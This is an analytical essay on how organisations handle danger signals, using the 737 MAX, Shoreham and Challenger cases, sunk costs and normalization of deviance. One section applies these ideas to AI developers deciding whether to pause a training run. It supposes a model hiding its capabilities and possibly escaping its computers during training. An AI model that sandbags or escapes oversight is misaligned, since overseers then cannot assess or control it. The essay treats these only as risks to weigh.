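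The chief project engineer, Michael Teal, told the committee's staff that avoiding simulator training was a "design objective". In 2013 managers turned down a backup airspeed indicator, partly because of its cost and partly because it might have led to simulator training. Boeing announced in July 2014 that pilots would not need the training, two years before the FAA provisionally agreed. These conditions favor motivated reasoning, because Boeing had publicly committed to a conclusion before it had the evidence.

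The larger engines changed how the plane handled in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could move part of the tail to lower the nose without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the plane and the oncoming air. In June 2013 Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because emphasizing that it was new might mean "a greater certification and training impact".

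### Warnings during design and production

Boeing's staff came across the main ingredients of both crashes years in advance. The House committee documents these danger signals and the company's responses.

| Date | Danger signal | Boeing's response |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | In a simulator, a test pilot took more than 10 seconds to react when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result "catastrophic" | Staff recorded the result in at least six internal documents, but Boeing still assumed that pilots would react within four seconds |
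| December 2015 | An employee who checked designs for the FAA asked whether a single sensor failure could affect MCAS | Boeing kept the single sensor |
| March 2016 | Flight tests led Boeing to give MCAS more power at low speed | Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if MCAS failed |
| June 2016 | An employee who checked designs for the FAA asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty | A colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately |
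| June 2016 | A test pilot had trouble countering repeated MCAS activations, and an engineer asked whether this was a safety issue | A colleague thought not, except that a pilot might gradually end up with the plane badly out of trim |
| August 2017 | Boeing found that an alert for disagreement between the two sensors did not work on most MAX aircraft | Boeing put off the repair until 2020 and told neither the FAA nor the airlines until after the Lion Air crash |

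One slow pilot in a simulator is a small sample, and Boeing could reasonably have asked for more tests before changing the design. Instead, its staff kept copying the result from one document to the next. Teal later played down the result by saying he had always known this kind of failure would be catastrophic if the pilots did not intervene. But the test was evidence about how often pilots would fail to intervene in time, which Boeing needed to know.

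The colleague who said MCAS would shut down was wrong, and nobody seems to have checked. That could be an honest error, but honest error is a less plausible explanation for all the responses in the table, because each one favored the existing design and schedule.

Some of the evidence also never reached the person who needed it, a case of structural secrecy. When Teal approved the more powerful MCAS in March 2016, he did not know that it depended on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had failed to counter it. He was relying on engineers he did not supervise. "None of them worked for me but all of them worked for me," he told the committee's staff.

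The clearest request to slow down came from Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the plant that assembled the MAX. In June 2018 he warned that schedule pressure was endangering quality and safety. At a meeting in July, he told the head of the 737 program that the military would halt production over such problems. According to Pierson, the program head replied that the military is not a profit-making organization. Boeing kept increasing production. The committee found no evidence that the factory problems contributed to either crash, so Pierson's warning may have been about a different danger, but Boeing could not have known that at the time.

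### Why the plane kept flying

The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had a near miss. A mechanic had just fitted a replacement sensor, and its false readings set off MCAS. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, recognized the problem and told the crew to flip two switches that cut power to the tail's trim motor, and they landed safely. The captain reported several warning lights in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches, so the next crew had no record of what had saved the plane.

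That flight showed that pilots could stop MCAS with a procedure they already had, but also that two pilots may not have been enough. Boeing and the FAA relied on the first conclusion. On November 6 and 7, 2018, they sent pilots instructions to use the existing procedure if a faulty sensor forced the nose down. Neither document named MCAS. The FAA later explained that it had deleted the name from its draft because a term missing from the pilots' manuals might confuse them in an emergency. Boeing described MCAS to airlines on November 10, after many of them had asked.

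At a meeting on November 27, a Boeing official told American Airlines pilots that MCAS and the trained pilot were both "part of the system". On this view, the plane did not depend on a single sensor, because the pilots were the backup. Mica Endsley, an expert on how people work with machines and a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, later disagreed. She told the committee that an MCAS failure looked very different in the cockpit from the fault the procedure was written for, and that this slowed diagnosis.

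Boeing and the FAA had other reasons to carry on. Lion Air had a poor safety record, and the European Union had banned it from 2007 to 2016. Investigators also rejected photographs that a mechanic had offered as proof of the sensor repair. The airline's problems were a partly reassuring explanation for the crash. But the captain had flown 737s for more than 5,000 hours, and poor maintenance does not explain why one bad sensor could bring down a plane.

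Boeing also expected to fix the software soon. At the November meeting, an official suggested "maybe six weeks-ish", and the FAA expected a fix by July 2019. A short wait for a fix makes it look safer to keep flying, but this reasoning holds only if the estimate is right. The plane was still grounded in September 2020.

In December 2018 Boeing told the FAA that it had not repeated its failure analysis after making MCAS more powerful. Boeing concluded that this broke no rules, and an FAA review early in 2019 agreed. The FAA then defended its decision not to ground the plane by saying it lacked the data to justify grounding. That put the burden of proof on those who wanted to ground the plane, even though a new aircraft had crashed and its maker had just disclosed gaps in its safety analysis. After the Ethiopian crash, China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did.

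### Applying the cost-of-delay rule

By December 3, 2018, the FAA had itself forecast that without a software fix the MAX would have more than 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, killing more than 2,900 people. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the committee, said he knew of no other certified airliner with such a forecast (Marco Eagle, *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes*, 2019). The agency told reporters that it had used the assessment to validate its instructions to pilots, and that a second assessment after the Ethiopian crash led it to ground the plane (Roll Call, 2019).

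The forecast of fifteen crashes assumed that 4,800 aircraft would fly for decades with the fault uncorrected, but the FAA was deciding whether to ground a few hundred aircraft that would fly for about seven months before the fix. Over the 30 years that the House committee gives as the fleet's life, the forecast equals one crash for every 9,400 aircraft-years, where an aircraft-year is one plane in service for a year. (Marco Eagle gives about 45 years, which makes the yearly risk lower.) An average of 375 aircraft flying until July would accumulate about 220 aircraft-years, so at the 30-year rate the chance of another crash before the fix was a little over 2%.

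If grounding a plane costs $10,000 a day and preventing a death is worth $10 million, grounding the fleet until July would cost about $800 million. Another crash would do about $1.9 billion of harm, using the forecast's average of roughly 190 deaths per crash. It would do another $2.1 billion if it grounded the fleet for 18 months, as long as the actual grounding had lasted by September 2020. Grounding the fleet would therefore be worthwhile if the chance of another crash by July were above 0.8/4, or 20%. On the FAA's own figures, the chance was lower than that, so it was right to let the MAX fly.

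However, the forecast assumed that only one pilot in 100 would respond wrongly when MCAS misfired. If the true figure was one in ten, and the risk of a crash rises in proportion, the chance of a crash before July was just over 20%, and the FAA should have grounded the fleet. The costs used here are invented, and different costs would change the threshold for grounding. But the decision depends mostly on how well pilots would respond, which Boeing had tested in a simulator in 2012. The committee found no evidence that the FAA had received the result.

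The crash itself should also have raised doubts about the forecast. By October 2018 the MAX fleet had flown roughly 170 aircraft-years, assuming steady deliveries. At the forecast rate, the chance of a crash that early was under 2%. Either Lion Air had been very unlucky, or the new instructions had made the plane more than 50 times safer, or the forecast was too low. One crash is weak evidence, and the FAA did the analysis only because of it. Still, it is hard to believe that the instructions made the plane that much safer when they did not name the software.

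The FAA and Boeing also had cheaper options than grounding every plane, and the rule sets a lower threshold for cheaper precautions. They could have stopped adding to the fleet, but Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAX aircraft between the crashes. They could also have trained pilots on MCAS in simulators, but in January 2019 Boeing proposed that pilots should only have to read about it. On March 1, nine days before the Ethiopian crash, the FAA warned that this might not be enough.

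### Did the FAA gamble?

The FAA's estimate of the danger was probably too low, so its decision was probably not a knowing gamble, although DeFazio said the agency "rolled the dice". Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the committee's staff a year later that he was not familiar with the details of the forecast. Asked whether the single sensor, the redesign and the faulty alert had raised serious red flags for him, he said they had not, because the design relied on pilots to intervene. The FAA would not tell the committee who had seen the forecast, so someone else at the agency could still have gambled knowingly.

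The FAA followed its usual procedure, but a procedure offers little protection if one of its inputs is an optimistic guess about pilots. HSToday reported that the Transportation Department's inspector general found the FAA's response to the crashes consistent with its process for assessing risk, though some areas needed improvement. A National Academies panel later made 13 recommendations for improving that process. The Columbian reported that the FAA declined to discuss the 2018 forecast with the panel.

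Of the FAA's judgments, that guess is the most likely to have been biased. It fit the design philosophy the agency had already approved, and nobody has produced a test of ordinary pilots that supported it. But it could also have been an honest error, since the FAA did not have Boeing's simulator result.

### What Boeing concealed

The evidence of concealment is stronger. The Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy over what its technical pilots told the FAA about MCAS. Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer signed a 2021 agreement that postponed the prosecution and contained what Judge Reed O'Connor called a confession to "all the elements" of the charge, The Texas Lawbook reported. But Boeing pleaded not guilty in January 2023, according to the Justice Department. The department decided in May 2024 that Boeing had breached the agreement, and the two sides negotiated another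 in 2025, ch-aviation reported.

Under the new deal, Boeing agreed to pay or invest another $1.1 billion and could choose its own compliance consultant (Fortune, 2025). O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025. He thought the deal did not secure enough accountability to keep passengers safe, but said he could not block it just because he disagreed with the government about the public interest (Michigan Public, 2025). A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal on March 31, 2026, so no jury will decide whether Boeing was guilty (Insurance Journal, 2026).

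Boeing admitted deceiving its regulator, but the admission does not show that anyone there expected the plane to crash. Someone could play down MCAS to avoid the cost of simulator training while sincerely believing that the software was harmless. In 2017 the 737's chief technical pilot boasted of saving Boeing "a sick amount of $$$$" by talking airlines out of simulator training. The boast shows that he knew how much money was at stake, but it is little evidence of how he saw the danger. A jury acquitted him of fraud charges in 2022.

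Bias and concealment probably reinforced each other. People already sure that a system is safe can see withholding details as avoiding needless paperwork. Outsiders who might have shown that the system was unsafe then lack the information to do so.

### Inspectors on the company's payroll

The FAA lets some Boeing employees, called authorized representatives, check designs on its behalf. In an internal Boeing survey in November 2016, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Asked about this in Congress, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, pointed out that 97% understood how to report pressure. His reply did not address employees who understood the process but were afraid to use it. The survey measured perceptions, so it cannot show how often pressure changed a decision.

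The arrangement failed even though representatives had noticed signs of danger. Authorized representatives took their questions about the sensor in 2015 and 2016 to Boeing colleagues, who reassured them, and the committee found no evidence that the 2016 concerns reached the FAA. At least four representatives knew about the simulator test, but the committee found no sign that any of them reported it, and the rules did not require them to. An internal check can therefore detect problems well and still leave the regulator uninformed, which is also a danger when AI companies assess their own models.

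FAA managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against their own technical experts, including in a dispute over lightning protection on the 787. In a draft survey of the agency's safety staff in 2020, 49% of respondents did not believe the agency would address safety concerns, and 43% thought it delegated too much to industry. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA did not analyze MCAS in detail until January 2019, almost two years after it certified the plane.

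Biased judgment does not explain these gaps in oversight. In March 2016, hours after Boeing's managers approved the more powerful MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The committee could not establish whether anyone had coordinated the two decisions. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash, and they may have reasoned soundly about the weaker system they thought they were approving.

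## Sunk costs and escalation of commitment

When a test pilot struggled with MCAS in 2012, Boeing had already agreed to cut Southwest's price if MAX pilots needed simulator training. It had also done design work that a change of plan would have wasted. The discount was a real cost of changing course, but the design work was a sunk cost, meaning money, time or effort that no later decision can recover.

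The sunk-cost error is letting costs that cannot be recovered affect a decision, as when people sit through a bad film because the ticket was expensive. It is one of several causes of escalation of commitment.

### Good reasons to finish

According to *A Return to the Dynamics of Escalation and Withdrawal Behavior* (Bowen and Radzicki, 1991), someone deciding whether to continue a project needs to know the benefits and costs of finishing, and the benefits and costs that arise only from stopping. Past spending matters only through its effect on these.

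Past spending often affects the future costs and benefits of continuing a project. If a bridge will be worth $30 million and needs another $10 million, finishing it makes sense even if the total bill is $100 million. Stopping may also bring cancellation fees, and the builder may learn something by continuing. *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (McAfee, Mialon and Mialon, 2010) argues that reacting to sunk costs is often rational because past spending carries information, a reputation for finishing has value, or time and money are limited. As an example of the first reason, a project that has used up its budget may be nearly done, or it may be much harder than anyone thought.

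A company can also overspend badly without making the sunk-cost error. Suppose a power plant will be worth $500 million, and its managers always believe they need another $300 million to finish it. Given that belief, they are right to continue each time, but after four rounds they have spent $1.2 billion. Their mistake is in the forecast, and ignoring past spending doesn't correct it. In a simulation by Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues, investment continues past the point where benefits equal costs even though nobody makes a decision error.

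### The experiments

Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, asked students to imagine running an airline that had put $10 million into a plane invisible to radar. When the project was 90% complete, a rival began selling a faster and cheaper one. Of 48 students, 41 (85%) said they would spend the last 10% of the money. Other students read that the company had spent nothing and that an employee had proposed using the last $1 million of research funds on such a plane. Only 10 of 60 (17%) agreed.

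The comparison is not quite fair, because another $1 million would get the first group a $10 million plane but the second group only a $1 million plane. Arkes and Blumer therefore reran the second version with a $10 million budget, and again 10 of 60 students agreed. But these students would have to spend ten times as much as the first group. No version offered a $10 million plane for $1 million without past spending, so some of the students who wanted to finish may have done so simply because it was cheap.

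Two of the other experiments avoid this problem. Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine having bought a $100 ski trip and a $50 ski trip for the same weekend, knowing they would enjoy the $50 trip more. More than half chose the $100 trip. The researchers also sold theater season tickets at full price or at a randomly assigned discount. Over the first five plays, full-price buyers used 4.1 tickets on average and discount buyers about 3.3. The difference had disappeared by the second half of the season.

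Sunk costs may also affect beliefs. When Arkes and Blumer asked students how likely the plane was to succeed financially, those told they had already spent the money put the chance at 41%, compared with 34% for those told they had not. Again, a nearly finished plane might really have better prospects. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether optimism led people to continue or people became optimistic to justify continuing.

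Students who had just learned about sunk costs in an economics course made the same choices between the ski trips as students who had never studied economics.

Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, pooled about 100 results from studies published between 1976 and 2013. For decisions about whether to put more into a project, the average effect was 0.44 standard deviations, which means a typical person who has already invested is keener to continue than roughly two-thirds of people who have not. Studies that failed to control for confounding factors, such as closeness to completion, found smaller effects if anything, which suggests that such factors don't explain the whole result. The effect also grew when more time passed between the first investment and the next. However, results varied widely between studies, and only three of the samples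 consisted of non-students who knew economics well.

### Does it matter who made the first decision?

In 1976 Barry Staw proposed a more personal explanation, that people invest more in a failing project to justify having chosen it. He asked 240 business students to play a financial executive at a struggling company. Half of them chose which of two divisions would receive $10 million for development, while the others learned that a previous executive had chosen. All the students then saw five years of results, in which the chosen division had done either well or badly, and divided another $20 million between the two divisions. Students who had picked a division that did badly gave it about $13 million. In the other three conditions, the chosen division received between $8 million and $9.5 million.

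Attempts to replicate Staw's finding have had mixed results. Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, put people in Staw's crucial condition and saw no escalation. Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993), in *Escalation Bias*, found little sign of it in seven comparisons on advertising and product design. The largest direct test, by Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers in *Economics and Business Review* (2021), used Staw's scenario with 365 Polish speakers. Participants gave more money to whichever division was doing well, regardless of who had made the first choice. But the study left out a step in which Staw's students had to write a justification of their choice, which may have mattered if escalation comes from self-justification.

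A preregistered test, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support for Staw. In a separate experiment, 285 business people on executive courses were generally more willing to continue a failing product when they were personally responsible for it. The effect of responsibility is probably real in some settings, but less dependable than the effect of money already spent.

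Ambiguous evidence can also lead people to escalate. In one laboratory experiment, people marketing a software product received either clear or ambiguous feedback, and then everyone received bad news. Those who had received ambiguous feedback put in more money, while those who had received clear feedback did not. People escalated less when they had a standard for judging the results. Danger signals are often ambiguous, so a frontier developer that hasn't decided in advance what a bad result looks like may be more prone to escalate.

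*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) pooled research on many possible causes of escalation and compared the theories behind them. The essay *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* draws on this work to argue that escalation is several behaviors, some more rational than others, including protecting one's image, managers pursuing their own interests at the owners' expense, and acting without enough information. Teaching people about the sunk-cost error would help with only some of these. According to the essay, the most convincing examples come from large organizations, but it suggests that pressures such as competition probably explain them better than psychology does.

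### The Shoreham nuclear plant

In the 1960s the Long Island Lighting Company, a New York State electric utility, decided to build a nuclear power plant at Shoreham. Its cost grew from $70 million to more than $6 billion, according to *Vicarious entrapment*, an article on how people take over other people's losing commitments. The company finished the plant but never ran it commercially.

In a 1993 case study of the Shoreham nuclear plant, Jerry Ross and Barry Staw argued that different forces kept the project going at different times. At first the economics looked good, since the Long Island Lighting Company expected demand for electricity to keep growing and nuclear power to be cheap. As costs rose, executives who had championed the plant had their reputations to protect. By the 1980s the company had a nuclear staff, large debts and lenders who expected the plant to open, and writing off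 the investment could have bankrupted it.

As the Shoreham project got worse, the company's reasons for continuing got better in one respect. A utility was much more likely to recover the cost of a plant from its customers if the plant operated, so abandoning Shoreham would have cost the company billions that it might otherwise have recovered. This was a real cost of stopping, so considering it was not a sunk-cost error, although the company's earlier decisions had put it in this position. A new chief executive took over in 1984 and at first kept trying to open the plant.

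Pressure from outside the company ended the Shoreham project. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, federal regulators required evacuation plans for the areas around nuclear plants. Suffolk County, where Shoreham stood, concluded in 1983 that it could not evacuate people safely and, with Governor Mario Cuomo's support, refused to take part in planning. The company held out until 1989, when it agreed to hand over the plant to the state for $1 in return for increases in the rates it could charge customers. It had kept going through years of bad news about costs, and the settlement made it affordable to stop.

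Shoreham is a single case, which Ross and Staw chose because the escalation was extreme. It can show how the reasons for continuing may change, but not how often companies escalate this way.

### Data centers, contracts and promises

AI developers have made much larger commitments. In November 2025, Sam Altman said OpenAI had committed to spending about $1.4 trillion over eight years, when its annualized revenue was about $20 billion. A total like this doesn't show how much a pause would cost, because its parts affect the decision in different ways.

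Money already spent on chips and buildings is sunk, and so is any future payment that a company must make whether or not it pauses. If the company can cancel a contract for a fee, only the fee counts against canceling. Data centers keep most of their value during a pause, because chips reserved for a training run can serve customers or test existing models.

Promises to investors are harder to classify. A developer that raised money by promising a new model may find it harder to raise more if the model is late, and a company that depends on new capital can't ignore that. Anthropic's share sale in November gave it more cash to survive a delay, but also increased the number of shareholders a delay could disappoint.

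Such commitments raise *C*, the cost of delay, and so the threshold for stopping. A company that counts them correctly is not biased, but it can still slow down too little. For instance, the supplier receives the cancellation fee that the developer pays, so the fee costs society much less than it costs the developer. A company also raises its own threshold when it keeps signing contracts on the assumption that it will never pause.

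Commitments can also encourage motivated reasoning about *p*, the probability of danger. Whether this has happened at AI companies is unknown, and the experiments can't settle it because they mostly involved students and none involved AI developers. Finishing a training run after a warning doesn't prove escalation, because finishing may have been cheap or the warning weak. Better evidence would be a developer's private estimates of the danger before and after it committed the money, or its responses to similar warnings early and late in different runs. OpenAI has accepted at least one costly pause, so past spending doesn't always prevent one.

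### A warning when the run is 90% complete

Suppose a developer has spent $900 million on a $1 billion training run when a test suggests that the model is hiding what it can do. As in the earlier example, the result raises the probability that the model is dangerous from 5% to about 17%. The developer is considering a three-month pause to investigate, which would avert $2.5 billion of expected harm if the model is dangerous. All the numbers are invented.

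| Item | Amount | Does it count against pausing? |
|---|---|---|
| Already spent on the run | $900 million | No, it is gone either way |
| Still needed to finish | $100 million | No, the company pays it now or in three months |
| Rent on the chips during the pause | $150 million | No, the company owes it either way |
| Profit lost by releasing later | $200 million | Yes |
| Penalty for late delivery to a customer | $30 million | Yes |
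| Storing and restarting the run | $20 million | Yes |

The pause costs $250 million, so the threshold is 10% and the developer should pause. If the developer wrongly includes the rent, the threshold rises to 16%, which 17% only just exceeds. If it also counts the $900 million as wasted by a pause, the threshold rises to 52% and it does not pause. The developer could reduce the cost of the pause by using the idle chips to serve customers.

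A small change in belief could have a similar effect. The students who had already invested in the radar-proof plane were seven percentage points more optimistic than the others. If a shift of that size carried over to this case, it would lower the developer's estimate from 17% to 10%, which is at the threshold.

Whether to scrap the run is a different decision, and being 90% done legitimately matters to it. Suppose the finished model would earn $1.5 billion, and scrapping it would avert $7 billion of harm if it is dangerous. With $100 million left to spend, scrapping gives up $1.4 billion, so the threshold for scrapping is 20% and the developer should pause but not scrap. If the same warning had come when the run was 10% complete, with $900 million left to spend, scrapping would have given up only $600 million. The threshold would have been about 9%, and the developer should have scrapped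 the run. A late warning is therefore less likely to end a run even when nobody is biased, which is a reason to test for danger early.

The developer might also reasonably want to finish the run to learn more. If the danger arises only when people use the model, the developer could spend the last $100 million, restrict access to the model and test it thoroughly. That argument fails if the model might do harm during training, for example by breaking out of the computers it runs on. Finishing the run would then be dangerous, and a team eager to finish has a motive to conclude that it is safe.

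## Normalization of deviance and the Challenger launch

People who escalate their commitment to a project usually know it is in trouble, but the engineers who kept launching the space shuttle despite damage to the seals in its booster rockets mostly didn't think theirs was. After each flight they examined the damage, judged it acceptable and flew again, until *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. The Presidential Commission that investigated the accident, chaired by former attorney general William Rogers, published enough documents for outsiders to trace the history of the seals flight by flight.

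The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent most of the next ten years in that paperwork. As she recounts in *Theorizing disaster* (2004), she expected to write about misconduct, because the Commission had described managers who broke rules to meet a schedule. In the thirteenth month she found that the three supposed violations she had chosen to study had been allowed under NASA's rules. She concluded that the accident was a mistake, and called the process behind it the normalization of deviance. According to *Astronomy*, her 1996 book displaced an earlier explanation based on groupthink.

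### How damage became acceptable

Vaughan found a repeated sequence of five steps. Engineers treated an unexpected test or flight result as a possible danger. They recorded it officially, analyzed it, and then declared it an acceptable risk, usually with a limit on the damage they would tolerate. Then the shuttle flew and came back. Engineers judged the next anomaly against that limit, although the original design had allowed no damage.

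Each round of accepting risk could look like good engineering. The shuttle was an experimental vehicle and came back from every mission with anomalies. Before the first launch, NASA had written a procedure for deciding which of the remaining risks it could accept. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, was astonished to find the phrase "acceptable risk" on charts for the boosters. Vaughan also found it on charts for other shuttle parts, where it meant that engineers had followed the procedure.

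Crews assembled each booster by stacking steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, with putty in front to keep the heat away. Gas pressure was supposed to push the first ring into the gap, and the second was the backup. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings.

In 1977 Thiokol pressurized a booster case with water to about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. Its analysis had predicted that the joints would close under pressure, but they opened by up to 0.052 inches, enough to raise doubt about whether the backup ring would seal. Thiokol did not expect significant problems. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". In 1979 he drafted a second memo, which his branch chief signed, that also called Thiokol's defense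 of the joint "unacceptable". The Commission found no reply. NASA later fitted larger rings and thicker shims to tighten the joint.

In November 1981, on the second shuttle flight, hot gas eroded a primary O-ring to a depth of 0.053 inches. This was the deepest erosion ever found on a field joint (a joint assembled at the launch site), but nobody reported it at the next top-level launch review. In December 1982, Marshall stopped treating the secondary O-ring as a dependable backup and reclassified the joint as a part whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required such systems to survive one failure, so the joint needed a waiver, which a headquarters official signed in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch.

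The tolerance for erosion was quantified after the tenth shuttle flight, in February 1984, damaged two joints. Thiokol calculated that a jet of hot gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of an O-ring, and showed in a laboratory that a ring missing 0.095 inches still sealed. Based on this margin of about 5%, Marshall decided that erosion was no reason to delay future launches.

In January 1985 the shuttle launched with its joints at 53°F, the coldest so far. Gas got past the first ring in two field joints and left soot behind it, and heat reached a second ring for the first time. Thiokol told Marshall that cold had made this more likely and that it might happen again on the next flight, but called the condition "not desirable but [...] acceptable". Its analysis was cut from 18 pages at one level of review to one page at the top level, and that page did not mention temperature.

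A flight that April exceeded the limit. When Thiokol opened one of the flight's nozzle joints in June, it found that the first ring had lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the calculated maximum, and had never sealed. Only the second ring, also eroded, had held back the gas. This was a near miss, an event that could have ended in disaster but did not, partly by luck. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, testified that the maximum applied only to rings that sealed. He blamed a leak test done at too low a pressure, which could let the putty hide a bad ring, and had later tests done at a higher pressure.

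But the leak test was damaging the seals, because it blew holes in the putty that focused hot gas onto the rings. As Marshall raised the test pressure on the nozzle joints from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56% and then 88%. Engineers at both organizations knew about the connection but accepted the damage because they wanted to be sure the rings sealed.

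Mulloy also placed a "launch constraint" on the shuttle after the April flight, then waived it for six flights in a row. The Commission thought this had compromised safety. Vaughan replies that a constraint required an extra review but did not halt flights, and that a waiver was a signed record that the review had taken place. Both accounts can be right, since the shuttle kept flying with the same joint after each review.

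### Why nobody stopped it

According to Vaughan, the warnings looked mixed to people inside NASA because several clean flights might follow one with O-ring damage. They looked weak when the damage seemed to be a fluke, and routine once damage was common. She argues that the pattern persisted because each decision to accept the damage reinforced the belief that flying was safe, because everyone took cost and schedule pressures for granted, and because of "structural secrecy", in which reviewers at the top depended on summaries from below.

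Cost could affect managers' attention quite directly. One booster manager told Vaughan that he spent far more time on the parachutes than on the joints. If a parachute failed, the booster sank and NASA had to pay for it, while eroded O-rings had no serious economic consequences.

Some engineers objected before the accident. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned his vice president of a "catastrophe of the highest order" if the joint failed. Vaughan writes that managers read "catastrophe" as routine because it was an official NASA rating shared by more than 700 shuttle parts. That seems right about the word but not the whole memo, which also described Boisjoly's "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight. He had accepted flying in normal temperatures, though, while a team worked on the joint. In October Robert Ebeling, another Thiokol engineer, began a report on that team's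 progress with the word "HELP!"

In August 1985 Thiokol and Marshall briefed NASA headquarters on the whole history. They recommended reducing the joint's movement "as soon as possible" and advised that it was safe to keep flying. The Commission judged that headquarters had heard enough that it should have required a fix before the next flight.

In December 1985 Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems that had been open for more than about six months. Thiokol's Brian Russell gave 17 reasons for closing the O-ring problem, though his team was still trying to solve it. Asked later why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." A clerk marked the problem closed on January 23, 1986, which Mulloy said was an error. *Challenger* launched five days later, and none of its readiness papers mentioned the O-rings.

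### The teleconference of January 27

On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature in Florida might fall to 18°F overnight. They arranged a conference call with NASA staff at Marshall and the launch site, and the call began in earnest at 8:45 that evening.

According to the Presidential Commission's reconstruction, the argument for delaying the launch was that cold O-rings might seal too slowly. When the motor fires, the joint opens within a fraction of a second, and the rings have to move with the metal to keep it sealed. Thiokol had told Marshall in August that the second ring should seal during the first 170 milliseconds, might not seal in the next 160, and would probably not seal after that. Cold rubber moves more slowly, and Boisjoly compared sealing the joint with it to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

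He had two kinds of evidence. On the 53°F flight, jet-black grease covered arcs of 80 and 110 degrees between the rings of two joints, far more than on any other flight. Thiokol had also imitated the joint by squeezing rings between plates and then moving the plates apart. At 100°F the rings stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F they lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F they had not regained it when the test ended after ten minutes.

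NASA's staff noticed gaps in the evidence. Soot had also passed a ring on a flight at 75°F, which suggested that temperature did not separate good flights from bad ones. Rings had sealed in two laboratory tests at 30°F, though not in a real joint. When someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he could only say that launching in such cold was "away from goodness".

Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended not launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous flight. That flight had produced the worst soot of any, so 53°F was an odd limit to draw from the engineers' physical argument, and it was easy to attack. The engineers chose it because the shuttle had survived a launch at that temperature, which is how everyone had been setting limits for years.

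Mulloy said that NASA had no launch rule for joint temperature, that 24 flights had succeeded without one, and that Thiokol was proposing a new rule on the eve of a launch. Under that rule, he said, the shuttle might not fly until April. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said that he was "appalled" by the recommendation, or by some of the reasoning behind it, but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice.

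Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Boisjoly went through his photographs again, and his colleague Arnold Thompson sketched the joint on a pad, but each stopped when he saw that he was not persuading the managers. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers relied on tests in which a ring with 0.125 inches cut out of it had still sealed, and on the second ring as a backup, although NASA had formally stopped counting on the second ring three years earlier. Back on the line, Thiokol recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

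Many of the people listening did not know that Thiokol's engineers still objected. Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle program, at about 11:30 that night to discuss the ships that would recover the boosters, and did not mention the O-rings. He later said that officials at his level had settled the matter and that no rule required him to report it. Aldrich and three other senior officials, including the launch director, testified that they had not known about Thiokol's objections.

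### Who had to prove what

At earlier reviews, Thiokol had to show that its boosters were ready to fly. Lund told the Commission that on the night before the launch, "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready." He realized only several days later that the roles had changed. Boisjoly described the same reversal of the burden of proof.

Nobody could have met the burden of proving that the seals would fail. Feynman pointed out to Boisjoly that such a proof would have been wrong, because only one of the six field joints failed in the cold. Under the decision rule, the engineers needed to show only that disaster was likely enough to justify waiting. Thiokol had at first suggested waiting until noon or the afternoon, which would have been a minor delay.

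Lund and Hardy did not behave like amoral calculators. Lund seems to have sincerely taken on a duty to prove the danger, and Hardy would have stopped if Thiokol had held firm. But the Commission concluded that Thiokol's management changed its position "to accommodate a major customer", which was also a motive, though Mason denied that NASA's remarks had made much difference to him. The evidence for sincere misjudgment is much stronger for the years of erosion before that night, since Vaughan found that the engineers who opposed the launch had themselves called the risk acceptable in the charts they prepared.

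Vaughan sees the teleconference as one more round of the same process, with the cold as the new anomaly. When she sent Boisjoly her manuscript, he objected: "You make us sound like puppets." His objection was reasonable, because the outcome that night depended on particular choices. Mason could have asked his engineers for a vote, and Mulloy could have mentioned the argument to Aldrich.

### What the temperature record could have shown

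During the teleconference the managers compared the temperatures of only the flights that had damaged O-rings. Those temperatures ranged from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. When the Commission included all the flights, it found damage on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or warmer, and on all four at 63°F or colder.

One of the 20 warm flights lost its boosters at sea, so nobody knows the condition of its O-rings. If damage had occurred at random among the other 23 flights, all four cold flights would have been among the seven damaged ones about once in 250 times. The evidence is somewhat weaker than this suggests, because the Commission chose the dividing line between warm and cold after seeing the data. The count also covers only field joints. If nozzle joints are included, ten of the 19 warm flights with known results had damage, which makes the effect of cold much harder to see.

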